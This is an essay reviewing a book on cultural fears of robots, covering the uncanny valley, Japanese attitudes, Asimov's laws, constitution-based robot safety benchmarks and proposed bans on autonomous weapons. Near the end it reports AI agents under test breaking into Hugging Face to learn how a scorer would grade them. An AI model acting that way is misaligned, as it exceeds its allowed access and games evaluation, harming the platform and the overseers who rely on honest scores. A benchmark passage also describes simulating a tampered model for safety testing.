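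Psychologists also have less confidence in the theory than they did in 2013. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants failed to reproduce the result of a related experiment published by Greenberg and others in 1994. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) confirmed an earlier step in the argument. They found across 22 laboratories that writing about one's own death brings death-related words to mind, but did not test whether it turns people against outsiders. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review of more than 600 studies, concluded that some of the effects are real, but most of the studies were too small and many individual results may be spurious.

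The other explanation is that people dislike things that cross category boundaries. The essay gives the example of Leviticus, which bans pork because pigs have cloven hooves but, unlike other cloven-hoofed animals, do not chew the cud. Zombies are disturbing for the same reason, because they are like humans but not alive. Androids are more disturbing, since one of the two categories they blur is our own. This is close to what Jentsch thought about Olimpia.

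Psychologists can also test this explanation directly by making figures harder to classify, but the results conflict. Among the work cited in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design* (2026), one study found that inconsistent realism deepens the valley but uncertainty about the category does not, while another found that both odd features and ambiguity put people off. If inconsistency is the main cause, androids disturb people because their parts don't match, and designers could fix that without anyone having to revise their idea of what a human being is.

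### The contrast with Japan

If the fear comes from Western religion and history, people elsewhere should feel less of it, and Barthelmeß and Furbach think this is true of Japan. The comic-book robot Astro Boy is a hero there, and one city lists him as a registered citizen. The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro has built an android copy of himself that can take his place in meetings, and Japanese researchers have tested humanoid robots with children in elementary schools.

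Astro Boy's story is similar to that of Frankenstein's creature. As MacDorman and colleagues recount, a scientist builds Astro Boy to replace his son and then rejects him, but a second professor becomes his mentor, and the robot grows up to fight crime. This fits the essay's reading of Shelley, in which rejection turns the creature into a murderer. It means that the same plot can end well or badly depending on how people treat the robot.

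The essay gives three reasons for the contrast, the first of which is religious. In Shinto, the traditional religion of Japan, all things have a spirit, even lifeless ones, and no rule forbids acting like God. The robotics pioneer Makoto Nishimura wrote in 1928 that if humans are the children of nature, artificial humans are its grandchildren. Shinto may be more of a popular explanation than a belief people actually hold. In earlier interviews that MacDorman and colleagues drew on, many Japanese researchers cited it as the reason Japan accepts robots, but none admitted to believing in spirits personally.

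The second reason is that industrialisation did less harm in Japan. According to Barthelmess and Furbach, it came mainly after the Second World War and raised living standards as it spread, so no one needed to fight the machines. This leaves out the first wave of industry, under the Meiji emperor (1868–1912), when textile mills were notorious for mistreating the young women who worked in them. A better argument is that, in more recent decades, Japanese companies that brought in robots usually retrained their workers instead of dismissing them, as MacDorman and colleagues note. By 2000 the country had ten times as many industrial robots per head as the United States. This experience would explain a relaxed attitude to factory robots without any appeal to ancient culture.

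The third reason comes from the historian Bruce Mazlish, who described four "discontinuities", or beliefs that set human beings apart from the rest of the world. Copernicus destroyed the belief that the earth is the centre of the universe, Darwin the belief that God created humans separately, and Freud the belief that the mind is rational and in control of itself. Intelligent machines are now destroying the fourth belief, that minds and machines work on different principles. Barthelmess and Furbach argue that Westerners dread losing this belief because they remember losing the others. The Japanese have no such memories because they never held these beliefs. In Buddhist thought, for instance, the mind is as restless as a wild monkey.

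This idea is elegant, but it could just as easily predict the opposite, since people who got used to Copernicus and Darwin might expect to get used to robots too. The contrast also does not fit the history of the uncanny valley, which a Japanese roboticist first described. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, relates it to an older Japanese source, the views on realism of the puppet-theatre playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon (1653–1724).

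### What the surveys found

MacDorman and colleagues set out most of the same cultural arguments, then tested whether the supposed difference exists. They recruited 731 university staff, most from Indiana University (479 Americans) and Osaka University (237 Japanese). Participants filled in a questionnaire and took two implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort pictures and words using two keys. If someone sorts faster when weapons share a key with robots than when weapons share a key with humans, they associate weapons more strongly with robots. The test is useful because people can't easily adjust their answers to match what they think they should feel.

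Only about one in twenty of the Japanese participants was a woman, so the fairest comparison is between the men.

| Measure | Japanese men | American men |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers robots to people (−3 to +3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth towards robots (−5 to +5) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Robots seem safe (−5 to +5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
| Implicit link of robots with pleasant words (0 = same as humans) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
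| Implicit link of robots with weapons (0 = same as humans) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Both groups clearly preferred people to robots and associated people with more pleasant things. The other four differences all favour robots slightly more in Japan, and all are statistically significant. Barthelmeß and Furbach therefore concede too much when they say that the study could not prove "any differences". They suggest that the highly educated sample may explain the result. This is a fair objection, which MacDorman and colleagues also raise, but it still leaves the contrast unproven.

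Another result is harder to reconcile with the essay. Participants who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them than the rest did (1.53 against 0.45). MacDorman and colleagues suggest that people without experience may be thinking of the humanlike robots of popular culture, while those with experience think of laboratory equipment. If so, stories about robots can make people like them more, even in countries where people grew up with *Frankenstein*.

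Later work has found much the same split between what people report and how they react. Diana, Kawahara and colleagues (2022), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, compared Japanese and Dutch participants, 320 of whom completed all the tasks. The Japanese expressed more positive attitudes in the questionnaire, but both groups showed the same moderate preference for humans in the implicit tests. The paper also reviews earlier surveys. In one, the Japanese were more positive about robots than the British, in another they were more negative, and in a third they trusted robots less than Germans did.

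In a 2007 survey of six countries, described by MacDorman and colleagues, Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and Mexicans the most negative. The survey recruited partly among robot enthusiasts, so it can't show how whole nations feel. But the United States and Mexico both have Christian majorities, so a Christian ban on playing God can't explain the difference between them.

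## The robots of 2011, Asimov's laws and what has happened since

The twelfth chapter of *IRobot – uMan* moves from stories to machines and covers the senses one at a time. Every sensor delivers only numbers, which a program has to interpret. A camera records the colour and brightness of every point in a picture, but the program has to work out where the cup ends and the table begins. Two microphones pick up a voice at slightly different moments, so a program can calculate the speaker's direction from the delay, but it must still find words in the sound. Chemical sensors, which stand in for smell and taste, each react to several substances, so a program needs the pattern across all of them to identify coffee or leaking gas. Touch matters most when a robot grips something, because it has to measure how hard it is pressing on an egg or a hand while it is still pressing.

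The book gives hearing and touch about two pages each, and sight and the chemical senses about one each. Sight has probably changed the most since the book appeared in 2011. In autumn 2012, a neural network won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years most machine vision researchers were using such networks.

### Logic, learning and selection

The rest of the chapter explains rationality through three methods. The first is propositional knowledge, which consists of statements that are either true or false. Suppose a kitchen robot has stored three of them:

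1. The left hob is on.
2. If the left hob is on, it is hot.
3. If the left hob is hot, no soft toy may lie on it.

The robot derives from the first two statements that the hob is hot. It then combines this with the third statement to derive that no soft toy may lie on the hob. If the stored statements are true, the conclusion must be true. The robot can also list the steps that led to it.

But the robot first has to detect that the hob is on, and an artificial neural network can learn to do this from pictures. The simplest network is a single artificial neuron. Suppose it has two inputs between 0 and 1, one for how red the hob looks and one for how bright. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "on" if the sum is above 0.5, otherwise "off". Both weights start at 0.2. The first picture shows a glowing hob with redness 0.9 and brightness 0.6, which gives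 a sum of 0.30 and the wrong output, "off". Training then raises each weight by half of its input, to 0.65 and 0.50. The same picture now gives 0.885, and the output is "on".

A ripe tomato on a cold hob, with redness 0.9 and brightness 0.5, would also give "on", so this neuron needs more examples and more inputs. Large networks have billions of weights, but training them still means adjusting the weights to reduce errors. No weight corresponds to a statement about hobs, so a network can't justify its answer as the logical program can.

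Genetic algorithms are useful when nobody knows what a good solution looks like. To make a robot walk, engineers can describe each possible gait as a list of numbers for the joints' angles and timing. A program tries out a hundred random lists, discards the slowest gaits, combines parts of the fastest, changes a few numbers at random and tests again. After many rounds, the robot may walk well even though no one worked out how. Engineers usually run the method in simulation because it requires a quick way to measure success and many trials in which the robot falls.

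"IRobot – uMan" gives logic only about a page, and neural networks and genetic algorithms about two each, although Furbach has spent his career on logic. Neural networks have since become by far the most successful of the three. As of late 2026, large networks trained on text and pictures write software, and some plan a robot's movements from a spoken request.

The typical robot is still an arm in a factory, as it was when the book came out, and humanoid robots remain rare by comparison. Factories installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024. According to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), 7,000 humanoids were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, many of them to research institutions or to companies collecting data for AI models. The number of humanoids is growing fast, and Yu (2026), in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000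 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, gives a much higher figure for half a year, though the two counts may not cover the same machines. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, said in May 2026 that it expected no mass adoption of humanoids in factories or homes in the near or medium term.

### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov set out three laws for his fictional robots in the story "Runaround" in 1942:

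1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first or second law.

Asimov explained in 1964 that he was tired of the Frankenstein pattern, in which robots destroy their creators. The essay reverses this, describing a plot in which the creator finally destroys the robot. Asimov thought of a robot as a tool, and people make their tools safe to use, for example by putting a hilt on a knife or a banister on a staircase.

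Barthelmeß and Furbach call Asimov's motive sound, but object that the laws imply that robots are dangerous in general, since their creators need the laws to protect themselves. This is a little unfair, because a safeguard implies only that harm is possible, just as a knife's hilt implies only that the knife can cut the person holding it.

"Runaround" itself contains a better objection to the laws. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch a material they need to survive. Speedy senses danger near the source, so the third law drives him back while the order drives him forward, and he runs in circles where the two balance. He stops only when one of the men walks into danger and the first law overrides everything else. Asimov built many of his plots on a gap or conflict in the laws, so his stories are poor support for installing them as they stand.

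### The essay's two answers

The essay's title asks whether we need Asimov's laws, and Barthelmess and Furbach first answer that we don't, or at least that we needn't teach them to our robots. They think robots pose no real menace and that the fear of them comes from culture and religion. Safe behaviour, they add, can follow from a machine's purpose. Engineers design cars that detect obstacles and brake to prevent accidents, so the cars protect people without a built-in law telling them to. Nevada was already licensing self-driving cars, and no one had asked for Asimov's laws in them.

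Their second answer concerns machines that people build to do harm. They point to the civilians killed by American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, countries with which the United States was not formally at war. They suspect that the public would not have accepted the same attacks so readily from manned aircraft. They therefore want a ban on building or using robots that violate the first law. Their example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits making and using chemical weapons and obliges states to destroy their stocks.

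The history of the fear can't support the first answer. A childhood bite may explain why someone is afraid of every dog, but we have to look at a particular dog to find out whether it bites. Similarly, the Golem and *Frankenstein* may explain why people expect robots to turn on them, but whether robots do so depends on sensors, software and the people in charge.

The two answers also seem to contradict each other, since robots pose no real menace in the first and need to be banned in the second. They are consistent only if the danger depends on what people build robots for, so that a drone meant to kill is dangerous but a car meant to prevent accidents is not. This position rightly holds people responsible for their machines, but it leaves out robots that cause harm nobody intended.

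In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking, and the safety driver wasn't watching the road. Barthelmeß and Furbach's favourite example of a safe machine thus failed because its safety feature had been turned off. Better design would probably have saved her, as they would no doubt say, but good design depends on people who take the danger seriously.

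A machine with no single purpose is also harder to design for safety. Avoiding people is part of a car's purpose, but a household robot that carries out any spoken request may slice bread or injure a child with the same arm movement. In January 2026 the IFR said that AI-based autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex, and called for robots to be certified to international safety standards and for clear rules on liability.

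### Written constitutions for robots

In 2009 roboticists gave a practical reason for ignoring Asimov's laws: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed this obstacle, because engineers can now put rules in plain English in front of every request. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind call such a list of rules a constitution. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), they tested how well different constitutions help a model recognise a bad instruction.

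For their ASIMOV Benchmark, Sermanet and colleagues needed dangerous situations, which they could hardly stage with real people. So they took ordinary pictures from homes and offices and had one model suggest a change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and another draw it. The first model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions to go with each new picture. The researchers drew further questions from 338,265 injury cases that American hospitals recorded in 2023, and from dilemmas in science fiction. People judged 1,140 of the instructions used for testing, and a model's score is the share of cases in which it agreed with them.

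They also had models write the rules. For the picture with the chainsaw, one rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A program merged thousands of these rules into a shorter list, leaving out duplicates and rules that conflicted with others. A model then looked for a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and amended the rule. For instance, Asimov's first law would stop a robot surgeon from making the cut that saves a patient, so the model added an exception for actions that minimise harm.

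Sermanet and colleagues tested each constitution under two conditions. In the second, they told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution strictly if it had one. This imitates a model that someone has tampered with.

| Rules given to the model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
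| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules inspired by science fiction, two rounds | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules drawn from pictures, ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Under normal conditions the rules make little difference. Asimov's laws add 1.5 percentage points, and the constitution with the best average adds about four. On the hospital questions alone, the laws slightly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score, from 90.6 to 92.0 per cent, but slightly lowered Gemini's, from 89.7 to 87.6. Even without a constitution, a model has evidently learned a good deal about safety from its training. This supports the claim that no one needs to teach robots Asimov's laws, though the reason here is training rather than brakes.

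The rules help much more when someone has reversed the model's judgement. Part of this gain comes from the design of the test, because a model without a constitution has no rules to follow and also has to answer a vaguer question. The rest probably comes from detail. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" works whatever the model thinks is good, whereas "avoid harm" depends on its judgement. But the constitution with the best average is nearly 300,000 characters long, and few people would check it. The science-fiction rules do almost as well at a twenty-fourth of the length, so the stories that Barthelmeß and Furbach blame for the fear of robots have turned out to be a decent source of safety rules.

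These scores measure whether a model can recognise a bad instruction, not whether a robot acts safely. In a live trial, the system objected to slicing a banana because its rules protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no constitution is perfect and that rules only work together with common sense. They also propose a separate "safety brain" to check every command before the robot moves. They didn't build it, but they tested the checking on seven dangerous commands to a self-driving car. With no constitution, the model caught five. It caught all seven once they told it to reason step by step and treat the situation as real. Seven cases are too few to rank anything. The proposal is close to what the essay recommends, since the safety would come from how engineers build the whole machine.

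Machines built without a harmful purpose no longer cause harm only by accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had built them to attack it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents did it mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Unlike the robots that Barthelmeß and Furbach had in mind, these agents were software without bodies.

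### Banning robot weapons

The proposed ban is worded too broadly. Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, and almost every robot does that. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, does nothing to help people in a fire. The law also doesn't fit the drones that prompted the proposal, because human crews flew them remotely and decided when to fire. A ban on machines that choose their own targets would not have stopped those strikes. The concern in the essay that unmanned aircraft make it easier to start a covert war applies equally when a person controls the aircraft.

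The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model than the essay makes it seem. Barthelmeß and Furbach admit that a ban would be hard to monitor, because anyone can arm a harmless drone. Chemicals pose the same problem, since chlorine both purifies water and kills soldiers. The convention deals with this by defining a weapon according to its purpose, which fits the essay's argument that the danger lies in what people build robots for. Drones would still be harder to monitor, because inspectors can count barrels of chlorine, but a software update may be enough to turn a piloted drone into one that selects its own targets.

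States have talked about such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules at a meeting in Geneva that November, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November the states agreed to develop rules within two years and left open whether these would be binding.

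According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflict zones, though not yet on a large scale. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations immediately. Farge notes that some observers and former officers now want states to consider a process outside the UN framework. The countries that banned landmines in 1997 took this route, but the United States and Russia never joined them.

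So the essay's second answer has wide support, but not from the states whose weapons matter most. It has also held up better than the first, because a machine built to find and kill people is dangerous regardless of how people have been influenced by stories like the Golem and *R.U.R.*

### Being unmasked as a machine

The book's last chapter is titled "Haben Sie Angst, als Maschine entlarvt zu werden?", or "Are you afraid of being unmasked as a machine?" Here the reader may turn out to be the machine, which reverses the usual worry about mistaking a machine for a person, as Nathanael does with Olimpia in "The Sandman". The title recalls Mazlish's fourth belief, that minds and machines work on different principles. If that belief is false, we learn more about ourselves than about robots. This need not be humiliating. Someone who learns that memory depends on chemistry remembers as well as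 before, and only people who had claimed not to be machines could be unmasked.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that by 2045 technology will have passed human understanding, and that people will extend their minds and bodies with artificial parts until they merge with robots. Barthelmeß and Furbach end their essay by suggesting that living with robots might then no longer be a problem, and by asking what would still separate an augmented human from a robot.

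One possible answer is origin, since a person with an artificial heart, artificial eyes and a brain chip was still born and grew up, while a robot was built in a workshop. On this view, no number of artificial parts turns a human into a robot. If material or abilities matter instead, the difference shrinks with each part, and it's hard to say which part would erase it. Merging with machines also wouldn't settle the question of weapons, because augmented people could still build armed drones.

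Asimov approached the same boundary from the robot's side in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). A robot called Andrew replaces his metal body with an organic one, but the law still does not recognise him as human. He finally has a surgeon alter his brain so that he will die. The World President declares him a man on his two-hundredth birthday, and he dies soon afterwards.
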